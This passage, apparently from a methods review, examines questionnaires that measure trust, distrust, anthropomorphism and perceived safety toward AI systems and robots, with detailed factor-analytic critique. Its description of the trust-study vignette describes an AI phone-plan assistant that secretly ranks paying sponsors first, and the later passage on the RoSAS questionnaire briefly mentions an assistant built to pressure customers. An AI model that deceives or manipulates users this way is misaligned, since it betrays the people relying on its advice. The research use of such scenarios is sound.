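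They also re-analysed one of the six studies to test whether separate trust and distrust scores are more informative. Twenty people completed four scenarios that differed in how much the agent revealed about its reasoning and learning. The total score was lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent showed what it had inferred from their input (p < 0.01). The separate scores gave weaker evidence of a difference. Mean trust was 4.50 in the first of these scenarios and 5.16 in the second, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Mean distrust was 2.55 in the first and 2.14 in the second, a difference that was not significant. If there was a real effect, splitting the scale made it harder to detect in this small sample.

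Trust and distrust changed differently across the scenarios, which Wright and colleagues see as support for two constructs. But two opposite measures of one attitude would also change differently, because one falls when the other rises. The researchers also report that trust correlated significantly with the agent's perceived reliability in all four scenarios, but distrust did so in only one. With twenty participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

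### The test with 1,485 participants

Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, showing 1,485 US participants videos of a chatbot and an automated car. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The car either drove safely through a city or approached a pedestrian crossing without seeming to slow down. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the risk of the failing car at 89 on average and that of the working chatbot at 8. After each video, they filled in the Jian scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

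| Index | One factor | Two factors | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or higher |
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or lower |

The two models differ only in that the two-factor model estimates the correlation between trust and distrust, while the one-factor model in effect fixes it at −1. The large improvement in fit is therefore direct evidence that the trust and distrust items are not perfect opposites. The two-factor model still misses the cut-off for RMSEA by a wide margin. One possible reason is that some trust items, such as "dependable" and "reliable", are near-synonyms and have more in common with each other than with the rest.

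The loadings make it clearer what goes wrong with one factor.

| Item, shortened | One-factor model | Two-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 2. Underhanded | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 3. Makes me suspicious | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4. Makes me wary | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Will cause harm | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 6. Gives me confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7. Provides security | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8. Has integrity | 0.74 | 0.75 |
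| 9. Dependable | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10. Reliable | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11. I can trust it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 12. Familiar to me | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The trust items have almost the same loadings in the one-factor and two-factor models, but the distrust items have much lower loadings in the one-factor model. The single factor is therefore little more than the trust factor, and the distrust items are weak indicators of it. The familiarity item is a weak indicator in both models. Wright and colleagues had the same problem with this item and suggest rewording or removing it.

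Scores on the trust and distrust items correlated at −0.70. Measurement error explains part of the gap from −1, since correcting for it with the two alphas (0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust) gives a correlation of about −0.77. But the −0.70 combines ratings of working and failing systems. People who watch a car ignore a pedestrian will mostly report low trust and high distrust, which pushes the correlation towards −1. The published means and standard deviations imply an average correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. This weaker correlation is more relevant to a company that surveys users of a single assistant.

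The group means are another reason to be careful with totals. The working chatbot scored 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, or 5.69 when distrust is reversed. The failing chatbot scored 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust, or 3.19 when reversed. For all four videos, reversed distrust was 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than trust, so a total would be 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the trust score from the same people. A reader who compares one study's total with another's trust score could mistake this gap for a real difference in trust.

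Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against reversing the distrust items or computing a total score. They recommend scoring trust and distrust separately and checking the scale's quality in each new study.

### The case for keeping the total

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two factors but concluded that the total score is fit for measuring trust in AI. In each of their two studies, 270 US participants read a short description of an imagined experience with an AI system and then filled in the Jian scale.

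The first study varied how well the system performed. In one vignette, an AI assistant had helped the participant choose a phone plan, which either suited them or had poor reception and too little data. Other participants read about a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis app. The second study varied integrity instead, and replaced the medical app with one for booking flights. Its phone-plan assistant either ranked plans by quality or, without saying so, put companies that had paid for a better position at the top.

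For every system, the total score was 1.6 to 2.3 points higher for the better version. The score was closely related to participants' intention to use the system, which the researchers measured with items such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Age, gender, education, general propensity to trust and the version of the vignette together explained 32–64% of the variance in intention, depending on the system. Adding the total score raised the explained variance to 70–88%.

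These results show that the total score responds to large differences between systems. They are weaker evidence about reliance, because participants only said what they would do with an imaginary system, right after saying how much they trusted it. The statements "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are also similar. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions, and they call for studies of actual behaviour.

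McGrath and colleagues explored the factor structure in the first study and tested it in the second, where the two-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09. The item about being wary loaded on both factors in the first study (0.40 on distrust and 0.48 on trust), but the results of the second study favoured placing it with distrust. The researchers compared two versions of the two-factor model that placed this item on different factors, but did not compare either with a one-factor model.

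Their main argument for the total is its high internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.94. But alpha can be high even when items measure two things, as the earlier example with two clusters showed. This happens with the Jian scale. The figures Scharowski and colleagues published imply that a twelve-item total would also have an alpha of about 0.94 in their data, even though the one-factor model failed there.

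A better argument for the total score is that it distinguished good systems from bad ones and correlated with intention. A total can do this even if it combines two attitudes, as long as both respond to the difference between the systems. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether separate trust and distrust scores would predict intention better. Their results support using the total to detect a broad improvement, but not to explain what improved.

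### The three-item short form

Twelve items are too many to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). They looked for items that contributed most to the scale's internal consistency and correlated strongly with its other items and with intention. The selected items ask whether participants are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it.

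All three items come from the trust factor, and none is about integrity. McGrath and colleagues conclude that performance matters most when people decide whether to trust AI, but the selection method may have contributed to this result. Seven of the twelve items belong to the trust factor, so a trust item has more similar items to correlate with than a distrust item. The intention items are also worded positively, which may favour positively worded trust items.

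The researchers tested the short form, the S-TIAS, in two further studies with 182 and 180 participants. In each study, everyone read about the phone-plan assistant, and about half used the full scale while the other half used the S-TIAS.

| Version of the assistant | Mean on the full scale | Mean on the S-TIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Good performance | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Low integrity | 3.19 | 2.92 |
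| High integrity | 4.79 | 5.30 |

The S-TIAS separated the good and bad versions at least as well as the full scale, and it predicted intention slightly better. But the two forms are not interchangeable, because the poorly performing assistant scored 0.8 points lower on the S-TIAS than on the full scale. Researchers who switched from the full scale to the S-TIAS during a study could therefore mistake the difference between forms for a loss of trust.

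The result for integrity does not show that the S-TIAS measures concern about dishonesty. Participants who read about the dishonest assistant learned that it had favoured sponsors and that their own plan was more expensive than they needed. They could have rated it unreliable because of the bad outcome alone. A harder test would use an assistant that gives good advice while hiding a sponsorship deal. The S-TIAS is suitable for tracking confidence in a system's performance during a long task, but researchers who study deception or manipulation need other items as well.

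### Does the scale measure distrust or reactions to negative wording?

Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues agree on the number of factors but disagree about how to score the scale. The argument for treating distrust as a separate construct has four steps:

1. If trust and distrust were one continuum, reversed distrust items would behave like additional trust items.
2. In several studies, they formed a factor of their own.
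3. The two sets of items must therefore differ in some way that affects people's answers.
4. They differ because trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

The evidence for the second step is good, and the third follows from it. The dispute is about the fourth step, because the items differ in more than their subject. Every trust item makes a favourable or neutral statement about the system, while every distrust item makes an unfavourable one. The distrust items also come first in the questionnaire, so order could contribute to the grouping. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the questionnaire itself could bias the answers.

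**The case for a wording artefact.** In *Distrust in (X)AI*, Scharowski and Perrig (2023) describe several ways negative items can create a factor even if people have only one attitude. Some participants settle into a pattern after the first few items and overlook the change in wording. Schmitt and Stults found in 1985 that one careless participant in ten can be enough to distort a scale's factor structure. Attentive participants may not see a negative word as the opposite of the positive one, a problem especially common in cross-cultural research. People with no strong opinion may choose answers near the midpoint for both kinds of item, which is reasonable but not what the researcher expected.

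A general tendency to choose high numbers would have a similar effect. Suppose that a single attitude accounts for 60% of the variance in each answer, this tendency for 10% and random error for 30%. Two trust items share both the attitude and the tendency, so they correlate at 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, as do two distrust items. Reversing a distrust item turns the tendency to choose high numbers into a tendency towards low ones, so a trust item and a reversed distrust item correlate at only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Two factors would fit these correlations exactly, but one factor could not. The trust score and the unreversed distrust score would correlate at about −0.67, close to the −0.70 that Scharowski and colleagues found, even though the example includes no separate attitude of distrust.

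The same tendency could explain another of their findings. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive mood, while distrust correlated at only −0.17. Distrust correlated at 0.46 with negative mood, while trust correlated at −0.32. Scharowski and colleagues interpret these unequal sizes as a sign of two constructs. However, the data also fit another explanation, that people who choose high numbers on every questionnaire pushed all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker.

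To support treating trust and distrust as two constructs, Scharowski and Perrig draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that they help people deal with uncertainty in different ways. Trust lets people act as if a bad outcome will not happen, while distrust makes them take precautions against it. Luhmann also considered distrust more emotional. Later theorists associated trust with feelings such as hope and confidence, and distrust with fear and cynicism. Brain-imaging research has linked trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

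If trust and distrust can vary independently, four combinations are possible. A newcomer to a chatbot may have little of either. Someone who has only seen it write good poems may have high trust and low distrust, while someone who has only seen it invent references may have low trust and high distrust. A person who has seen both may, like Anna, score high on both. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a single trust score cannot distinguish a newcomer who knows little about the chatbot from a disappointed user who distrusts it.

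The System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that mixes positive and negative statements about how easy a product is to use, can also split into two factors. Lewis and Sauro still recommended a single score because no theory of usability predicts a split between positive and negative items. Theories of trust do predict such a split, so this reason for a single score does not apply to the Jian scale.

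Carelessness is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scharowski and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, and Wright and colleagues discarded contradictory questionnaires, yet two factors remained in both studies. Wright and colleagues' filter may even have removed evidence for the two-construct view, since it would exclude someone who gave a 5 to every item because she felt both trust and distrust.

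The theory is still open to doubt. A person who trusts a chatbot with poems but distrusts its references has opinions about two tasks, and each opinion could lie on a single continuum from distrust to trust. Her apparent ambivalence might disappear if a questionnaire asked about each task separately. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, whose work on trust in organisations influenced much of the research on AI, objected in 2007 that researchers who claimed to study distrust had only reversed their measures of trust. McGrath and colleagues say they cannot rule out a wording artefact.

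More factor analyses of the same twelve items will not settle the dispute, because all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively. Three kinds of data would help.

To test whether trust and distrust are separate constructs, researchers could write positive and negative items for each and present them in random order. The trust items might include "I am confident in the AI" and "I lack confidence in the AI", and the distrust items "I suspect that the AI hides things from me" and "I believe that the AI is open with me". Two constructs would be supported if the items grouped by subject (trust or distrust), and a wording artefact if they grouped by positive or negative wording.

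With balanced items, researchers can test a model with one trust factor and a separate method factor for wording. They could also include a questionnaire on an unrelated subject that mixes positive and negative statements. If people who answer that questionnaire inconsistently also answer the trust questionnaire inconsistently, the method factor probably reflects a response habit.

*Different relations with behaviour.* Luhmann's theory suggests that trust should predict whether people accept advice, and distrust whether they take precautions such as checking sources. Scharowski and colleagues propose testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If distrust scores predicted checking among people with the same trust score, they would be useful whatever their cause. An experiment that changed either trust or distrust without changing the other would be stronger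 evidence for using two scores.

On current evidence, the twelve items do not form the single scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury intended, but it is unclear whether the second factor is distrust, a wording effect or both.

### What to compute and report

Researchers can avoid having to decide between the two explanations. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, the total mixes them. If the second factor comes from a tendency to choose high numbers, the total is actually better than the trust score alone, because reversing five of the items cancels most of that tendency. Reporting both averages covers both cases, since readers can calculate the total from them:

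Trust = mean of items 6 to 12

Distrust = mean of items 1 to 5, without reversal

Total = (7 × Trust + 5 × (8 − Distrust)) / 12

Researchers should choose their main outcome before they collect data, so that they can't pick whichever of the three scores gives the most favourable result. For each group, they should report the mean, standard deviation and reliability of both scores, and the correlation between them. Calculating the correlation within groups prevents a large difference between a good and a bad system from inflating it. The number of people who score above the midpoint on both scales is also useful, because it shows how common users like Anna are.

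Researchers with several hundred participants can compare the one-factor and two-factor models in their own data. For smaller studies, Scharowski and colleagues suggest sharing the data so that others can combine the datasets. Researchers who need a total score to compare with older work can report it as an additional result and note how they calculated it.

The familiarity item can distort the trust score in any study that follows users over time. If familiarity rises by 2 points over a month of use and nothing else changes, the trust score rises by 2/7, or about 0.3 points. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis without the item.

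For the company that added explanations to its assistant, a rise of 0.6 in the total could mean that trust alone rose by about 1.0 or that distrust alone fell by about 1.4. The explanations could also make the assistant's strengths and errors easier to see. If trust then rose by 0.5 and distrust by 0.7, the total would not change.

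## Measuring how human-like an AI system seems

*Anthropomorphism* means seeing or treating a non-human thing as human-like. Researchers measure it in studies of AI assistants because people who find an assistant human-like may overestimate its abilities, tell it private things or let it influence them. But the word covers several things that do not always occur together.

In an invented example, Omar uses a text-only assistant that writes in the first person and tells him it is sorry he slept badly. He says the assistant has no feelings, but he still thanks it after most answers, and last week he told it about an argument with his sister. He has never talked to his car or his plants.

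| Meaning of anthropomorphism | Omar's case | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A system has a human-like appearance, voice or way of writing | "I'm sorry you slept badly" | Counts of human-like features, or ratings of how human-like it looks or sounds |
| A person attributes a mind to the system | He denies that it has feelings | Questions about whether it can feel, intend or be conscious |
| A person behaves socially towards the system | He thanks it and confides in it | Records of what people write and do |
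| A person tends to see things in general as human | He doesn't | Questions about many kinds of non-human things |

Researchers can count an AI system's human-like features without asking users. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) listed 14 human-like behaviours in text, such as describing a personal history or expressing empathy, and looked for them in 19,200 messages from four AI systems. Language models did most of the labelling. Such counts still involve judgement. When three people labelled the same messages, they agreed 87% of the time on whether a message claimed a personal history, but only 56% of the time on whether it showed empathy, little better than chance.

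Many researchers measure a person's general tendency to see non-human things as human-like with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which asks about the minds, emotions and free will of various non-human things. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) used it alongside a separate measure of how human-like one language model seemed. The tendency depends on a person's situation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who were told they were the type to end up alone attributed more mind to AI agents. Researchers who compare users of a companion app with other people should therefore measure loneliness too.

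### The Godspeed questionnaires

Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, wanted to give robot developers an alternative to writing their own questions. They published five short scales, one for each concept in the title, which became known as the Godspeed questionnaires. Animacy means how alive a robot seems. All five use paired adjectives with answers from 1 to 5, and researchers average the answers within each scale. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs:

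- fake–natural
- machinelike–humanlike
- unconscious–conscious
- artificial–lifelike
- moving rigidly–moving elegantly

This average combines two of the meanings in Omar's table, since "moving rigidly" describes a feature of the robot and "unconscious" concerns its mind. Someone who thinks a robot moves and talks like a person but has no inner life could give it the same score as someone who finds it moderately human-like in every way.

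Bartneck and colleagues adapted the pairs from a six-item questionnaire by Powers and Kiesler. To support the paired format, they cited a correlation of −0.23 between ratings of "human-likeness" and "machine-likeness" in that earlier work. This correlation is better evidence against the format, because ratings of true opposites would have a correlation close to −1, and these ratings shared only about 5% of their variance. People can evidently find a machine both human-like and machine-like, but the paired format forces them to choose. The Jian scale has a similar problem when researchers treat trust and distrust as opposites.

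In the two studies available in 2009, the anthropomorphism scale had alphas between 0.86 and 0.93. The animacy scale had an alpha of 0.70 in one study. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledged that construct and criterion validity would be difficult to establish in such a young field. They argued that the scales had content validity because experts had written the original questionnaires and advised on the new ones. They also invited psychologists to test the scales further.

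The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* page rates the original publication at 23%, half the rating of the Jian scale. It credits the paper with defining its constructs, choosing items that match the definitions, listing the final items and reporting reliability. (Four of thirteen criteria would be 31%, so the published percentage seems slightly too low.) The unmet criteria include a factor analysis, a second test of the structure, a large enough sample and a test of validity. The paper therefore showed that the items within each scale correlate, but not that the five scales measure different things.

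### Do the Godspeed scales measure different things?

The uncanny valley is the idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a robot is almost but not quite human and becomes eerie. Testing this idea requires measuring human-likeness separately from liking. In *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, Ho and MacDorman (2010) had people rate robots and computer-animated characters. But *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ho and MacDorman, 2017) reports that the anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability scales correlated at between 0.67 and 0.89.

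Measurement error makes these correlations lower than the true ones. If each scale had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for this error would raise the highest correlation from 0.89 to about 0.99 (0.89 / 0.90) and the lowest to about 0.74. The two most closely related scales would then be practically the same measure, but the two least closely related would still differ noticeably.

Part of the overlap comes from the design of the scales. The pair artificial–lifelike belongs to both anthropomorphism and animacy, but this shared item would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 if all the other items were unrelated. A more general cause, according to Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, is that many pairs set a pleasant word against an unpleasant one. A participant who likes a robot may choose the pleasant word each time. Ho and MacDorman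 add that people tend to associate humanness with other good qualities, so some of the correlation may be real.

Later factor analyses do not support the strongest version of this criticism, that the scales measure only one general impression. In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020) describe an analysis with 215 participants. Most likeability and intelligence items formed their own factors, but several anthropomorphism items belonged more closely with animacy, and several animacy items with anthropomorphism. In *Factor Analysis of the Polish Version of Godspeed Questionnaire (Gqs)*, Szczepanowski, Niemiec and colleagues (2023) gave a Polish translation to 195 people and found separate factors for anthropomorphism, perceived intelligence, likeability and perceived safety, but not for animacy.

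Anthropomorphism and animacy are therefore hard to tell apart. Likeability is a separate factor, but it may still correlate strongly with both. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.97 for all the Godspeed scales and a satisfaction questionnaire combined. This is consistent with a general favourable impression influencing all the answers but, as with the Jian scale, a high alpha does not establish that there is one.

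This overlap also affects meta-analyses. Mara, Appel and Gnambs combined 49 studies with 3,556 participants to examine how likeability changes with human-likeness, using the Godspeed scales for both. If a pleasant impression raises both scores, some of the positive relation in such data comes from the questionnaire. Similarly, if a company gives its assistant a friendlier voice and both scores rise by half a point, it can't tell from the scores whether users found the voice more human or just nicer.

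Human-likeness and emotional reactions can be measured separately. Ho and MacDorman developed new scales for humanness, attractiveness and eeriness, and tested the revised versions with 1,311 students who watched videos of robots, animated characters and real people. Humanness and eeriness correlated at only 0.04. But one humanness item runs from "mechanical movement" to "biological movement", so the scale suits characters that people can watch.

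### Four alternatives

Researchers have proposed several replacements, which differ mainly in what they count as an impression of a machine.

| Questionnaire | Scores | Items | What people rated in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) | Warmth, competence, discomfort | 18 | Robots as a category and pictures of robots |
| Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES) | Sociability, agency, animacy, disturbance | 16 | Pictures and videos of robots, then a real robot |
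| Artificial Social Agent (ASA) questionnaire | 19 constructs, some with separate parts | 90, or 24 in the short form | 30-second videos of 13 artificial agents and a dog |
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire (PMQ) | Competence and dependability, human-likeness, flexibility | 18 | Speech interfaces |

**RoSAS** replaces the word pairs with single words, so participants can call a robot both "organic" and "strange". Its developers combined the Godspeed items with words from research on how people judge one another, then used factor analysis to choose six words for each score. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) page rates this work at 85%. One of the two unmet criteria is that the final items should capture the construct as the developers defined it. They define warmth as whether something intends to help or harm, but the warmth items are "happy", "feeling",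 "social", "organic", "compassionate" and "emotional". An assistant designed to pressure customers into buying could score well on most of these.

Most of the original evidence for RoSAS came from pictures, so other researchers tested it with physical robots. *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2017) used a task in which people handed objects to a robot, and confirmed that the items for each score measured one thing. Scheunemann and colleagues had 36 people play with a small ball-shaped robot that behaved slightly differently in each of three sessions. Participants completed RoSAS and Godspeed after every session, then chose which version they would like to meet again at the end of the study. Warmth and competence predicted these choices better than any other score from the two questionnaires. This is useful evidence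 about preference, but the sample was small, and a robot can be warm and competent without seeming human.

The structure of RoSAS may also be less stable than its rating suggests. In *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version*, Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues tested a translation with 185 people. The original model fitted poorly, and they kept only 11 of the 18 items.

**HRIES** adds agency, the impression that a robot is rational and acts intentionally. Spatola and colleagues began with 44 words and removed seven near-synonyms. After 360 people each rated one of 20 robots on the remaining 37, they kept the four most central words for each of four factors. The four-factor model fitted well in a second sample of 235 people who watched a video of a robot (CFI 0.97, RMSEA 0.04). It also fitted well when 1,086 people rated five other robots.

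Spatola and colleagues stress that the four factors in HRIES explain 72% of the variance in the answers, compared with 44% for RoSAS. But choosing the items closest to the centre of each factor raises this figure almost automatically, and the researchers acknowledge that this choice also narrows what the scale covers. The gain in coverage is clearer, because HRIES separates agency from looking alive and can therefore distinguish a robot arm that seems to plan its work from a doll that only looks like a person.

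More than 100 researchers developed the **ASA questionnaire** to try to create a common standard. *The Artificial-Social-Agent Questionnaire* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes et al., 2022) describes how they reduced 431 possible items to 131 and then tested those with 532 people. The agents were unusually varied, from the voice assistant Siri and the chess computer Deep Blue to the film robot Chappie. The researchers picked agents for which qualities such as likeability and human-like appearance did not always go together. They also removed the average differences between agents before the factor analysis, so that these differences could not make unrelated items look similar. The studies behind the Godspeed correlations did not take both precautions, which makes those correlations harder to interpret.

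The questionnaire has separate scores for human-like appearance and natural behaviour. A dog had a higher total score than all thirteen artificial agents, so the total does not measure human-likeness. A model with all 19 constructs was too complex to compute, so the researchers tested smaller groups of constructs. They accepted some overlap between two constructs when experts considered both important. Participants judged another person's interaction after watching half a minute of video. The short form uses one item for each construct or part of a construct, which is enough only for an overview.

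**The PMQ** measures what people think of a machine as a conversation partner. In *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) reduced 51 word pairs to 23 in a sample of 390 people, and to 18 after further tests with 117 and 254 people. They repeated the questionnaire after 12 weeks and again 4 weeks later, a check that most developers of trust scales skip, and found that scores were fairly stable. As they had predicted, PMQ scores did not correlate with scores on the IDAQ, which measures a person's general tendency to see things as human, so the IDAQ can't replace questions about a particular system.

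None of the PMQ's items requires the system to have a body. Its human-likeness score uses word pairs such as life-like/tool-like, personal/generic and social/transactional, so it is the best of the four candidates for a text chatbot, although its developers tested it on speech interfaces. The score also includes warm/cold and empathetic/apathetic, so a chatbot that writes like a grumpy person may score lower on human-likeness than it should.

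Researchers who also measure trust should check whether their questionnaires share items. The PMQ's competence score includes dependable–unreliable, and the HRIES sociability score includes "trustworthy." If a study reports that people trust robots more when they rate them as more sociable, some of that correlation may arise because both questionnaires ask nearly the same question.

### Using the questionnaires with a text chatbot

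A text chatbot doesn't move, so Ibrahim and colleagues dropped the Godspeed item about movement and used the other four. They asked 1,101 people to talk to a chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes about everyday subjects such as planning a trip. They instructed one version to behave as if it had feelings, a body and a personal history, and to build a relationship with the user. They instructed the other to avoid the word "I", deny having feelings and show no empathy.

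| Item | Human-like version | Plain version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake–natural | 4.20 | 3.71 | 0.49 |
| Artificial–lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 | 0.91 |
| Machine-like–human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 | 0.98 |
| Unconscious–conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

The questionnaire clearly detects a large change in how a chatbot writes, but the average hides the fact that people rated the plain version slightly higher for being conscious than for being human-like, even though it was instructed to deny any inner life. Some may have taken "conscious" to mean attentive or aware of what they had written, just as people seem to take "honest" to mean accurate when they rate an AI. Participants who rated the human-like version as conscious may instead have been reporting what it told them about itself. Researchers who want to know whether users think a chatbot has a mind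 need plainer questions, such as whether it can feel pain or want something, and should report the answers separately from ratings of its style.

### What people say and what they show

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured anthropomorphism indirectly. Before learning the purpose of the study, participants wrote a short description of the chatbot, which the researchers analysed with AnthroScore. This method uses a language model to compare the probabilities of a human pronoun and a non-human one appearing where the writer mentions the chatbot. In an invented example, "she" would be more likely in "___ listened patiently", and "it" in "___ crashed twice".

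The human-like version scored higher than the plain version on both measures. On AnthroScore, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one for the typical description of the human-like version, and three times as likely for the plain version. The plain version scored near the midpoint of the questionnaire's scale, but its AnthroScore suggested that people mostly described even this version in terms that suit a person. Ordinary words for a conversation, such as "friendly" or "explained", may be enough to produce that result.

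It is also unclear how strongly the language measure responded. On the questionnaire, a randomly chosen user of the human-like version gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the plain version about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. If the analysis included all 1,101 descriptions, the published test statistic for AnthroScore would put this figure at only 52%. A difference that small would not be significant in a sample of this size, yet Ibrahim and colleagues report a significant one, so they may have excluded some descriptions. Agreement between group averages also does not show that the people who rated the chatbot as human-like were the ones who wrote about it that way.

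Other studies suggest that how people treat a chatbot can differ from what they say about it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) uses the term "bounded personhood" for strong emotional bonds with chatbots that users still refuse to regard as human. Some users of Replika, a companion app, felt morally responsible for their chatbot whether or not they thought it had human abilities. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people gave more emotional support to a chatbot that used non-verbal cues, but when asked afterwards, they were no more willing to offer it practical help. The researchers suggest that people respond automatically during a conversation and think more carefully when they fill in a survey. However, comforting someone and doing them a favour are different acts, so a fairer test would measure the same act in both the conversation and the survey.

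Researchers sometimes distinguish mindful anthropomorphism, a deliberate judgement that a machine is human-like, from mindless anthropomorphism, a social response that people give without such a judgement. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) found that giving a chatbot a personality affected only the mindless kind. The study had 76 participants, and its statistical models explained 19% of the variance in mindless anthropomorphism and 12% in mindful anthropomorphism, so it is weak evidence of a real difference between the two.

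Two studies measure anthropomorphism through language alone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined how people wrote about AI companions they had lost through updates or shutdowns. Those who called the companion a partner or family member expressed intense grief, while those who described it as a tool complained about the service. The study inferred both anthropomorphism and grief from the same passages, so the link between them may partly reflect a dramatic way of writing. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) developed a measure that rates each message for whether the user attributes a mind to the assistant. It also covers the assistant's statements about itself and the user. They checked the measure with trained coders, but the users in their experiment were language models playing people, and the results changed depending on which model played the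 user. The measure still needs to be tested on real conversations alongside a questionnaire.

Social behaviour is ambiguous too. Omar may thank the assistant because he thanks everyone. He may confide in it because he thinks nobody is there to judge him, which would be a sign that he does not attribute a mind to it. A low correlation between his answers and his behaviour would not show that either measure is wrong.

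A study of a text assistant can distinguish these possibilities by first asking people to describe the assistant in their own words, because adjective pairs such as machine-like–human-like may influence the words they choose. Participants can then rate its style with the PMQ's human-likeness items and answer separate questions about its mind. If the study also records conversations, researchers can ask some participants why they thanked the assistant or told it something private, which would help interpret that behaviour.

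## Measuring perceived safety and comfort

The Godspeed series includes a scale for perceived safety. Participants rate their own emotional state from 1 to 5 on three pairs of adjectives:

- anxious–relaxed
- agitated–calm
- quiescent–surprised

These pairs all describe the person's mood rather than the robot. The scale's developers assumed that people who think a robot is dangerous will feel tense, so researchers could infer perceived danger from mood. But people can be tense or calm for other reasons. For example, a patient about to have robotic surgery might think the robot is very safe but get a low score because she is anxious about her diagnosis. A warehouse worker who has walked past the same robot arm for years might feel calm beside it on the day its sensor fails, and get a high score although he is in danger. A better questionnaire would correct the patient's score, which misrepresents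 her opinion of the robot, but not the worker's, which accurately reflects a mistaken opinion.

The third pair also causes a problem because it runs in the opposite direction. Someone who is completely relaxed, calm and quiescent answers 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7. Someone who is completely anxious, agitated and surprised answers 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.3. Researchers who forget to reverse the third pair shrink the difference between these two people from 4 points to 1.3.

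Even after reversal, the "quiescent/surprised" pair may not belong with the others. The developers tested it on 16 people who watched an industrial robot arm move at different speeds. Fast movements made them both surprised and anxious, so the reversed pair correlated at more than 0.7 with the other two. But surprise can be pleasant in other situations, such as when a chatbot gives an unexpectedly good answer. "Quiescent" is also a rare word.

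Published reliability figures are mostly poor. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* reports an alpha of −0.27 before reversing the third pair and 0.72 afterwards. The researchers still excluded the scale from their analysis because they thought its items fitted perceived safety badly. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), reversing the pair raised alpha from 0.37 to only 0.54, and the researchers dropped the scale too. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), a 38-participant study of a cleaning robot, reports an alpha of 0.63. When Oliveira and colleagues used a Portuguese translation, "quiescent" did not load adequately on any factor. Szczepanowski and colleagues had better results in Polish, where perceived safety formed its own factor.

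*Empathic Prompting* (2025) used the scale with a chatbot and reworded the items so that agreement always meant a calmer state. Alpha was 0.48, but this estimate is very imprecise because few people took part. Participants gave low ratings for feeling relaxed rather than anxious but middling ratings for feeling calm and serene, so the reworded items evidently still did not measure one thing.

### The perceived danger scale

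*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry et al., 2025) argues that researchers had no valid tool for measuring how dangerous a robot seems. Existing robot questionnaires treated safety as one part of something larger and concentrated on emotions. Godspeed also defines perceived safety in terms of danger without explaining what danger means. Outside robotics, researchers had asked groups such as young tourists in London about danger, but had not developed their questions into a tested scale.

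Molan and colleagues define perceived danger as the expectation of harmful consequences from a real or imagined interaction. They do not consider it the exact opposite of perceived safety, because people rarely think about being safe until something threatens them. They wrote 22 items based on this definition and earlier questionnaires, then tested them in four studies.

In the first study, 340 people each watched one of four videos. One showed a large robot arm flipping a person upside down and launching them out of a chair. Participants answered questions as if they were the person in the video. Factor analysis of their answers produced four dimensions.

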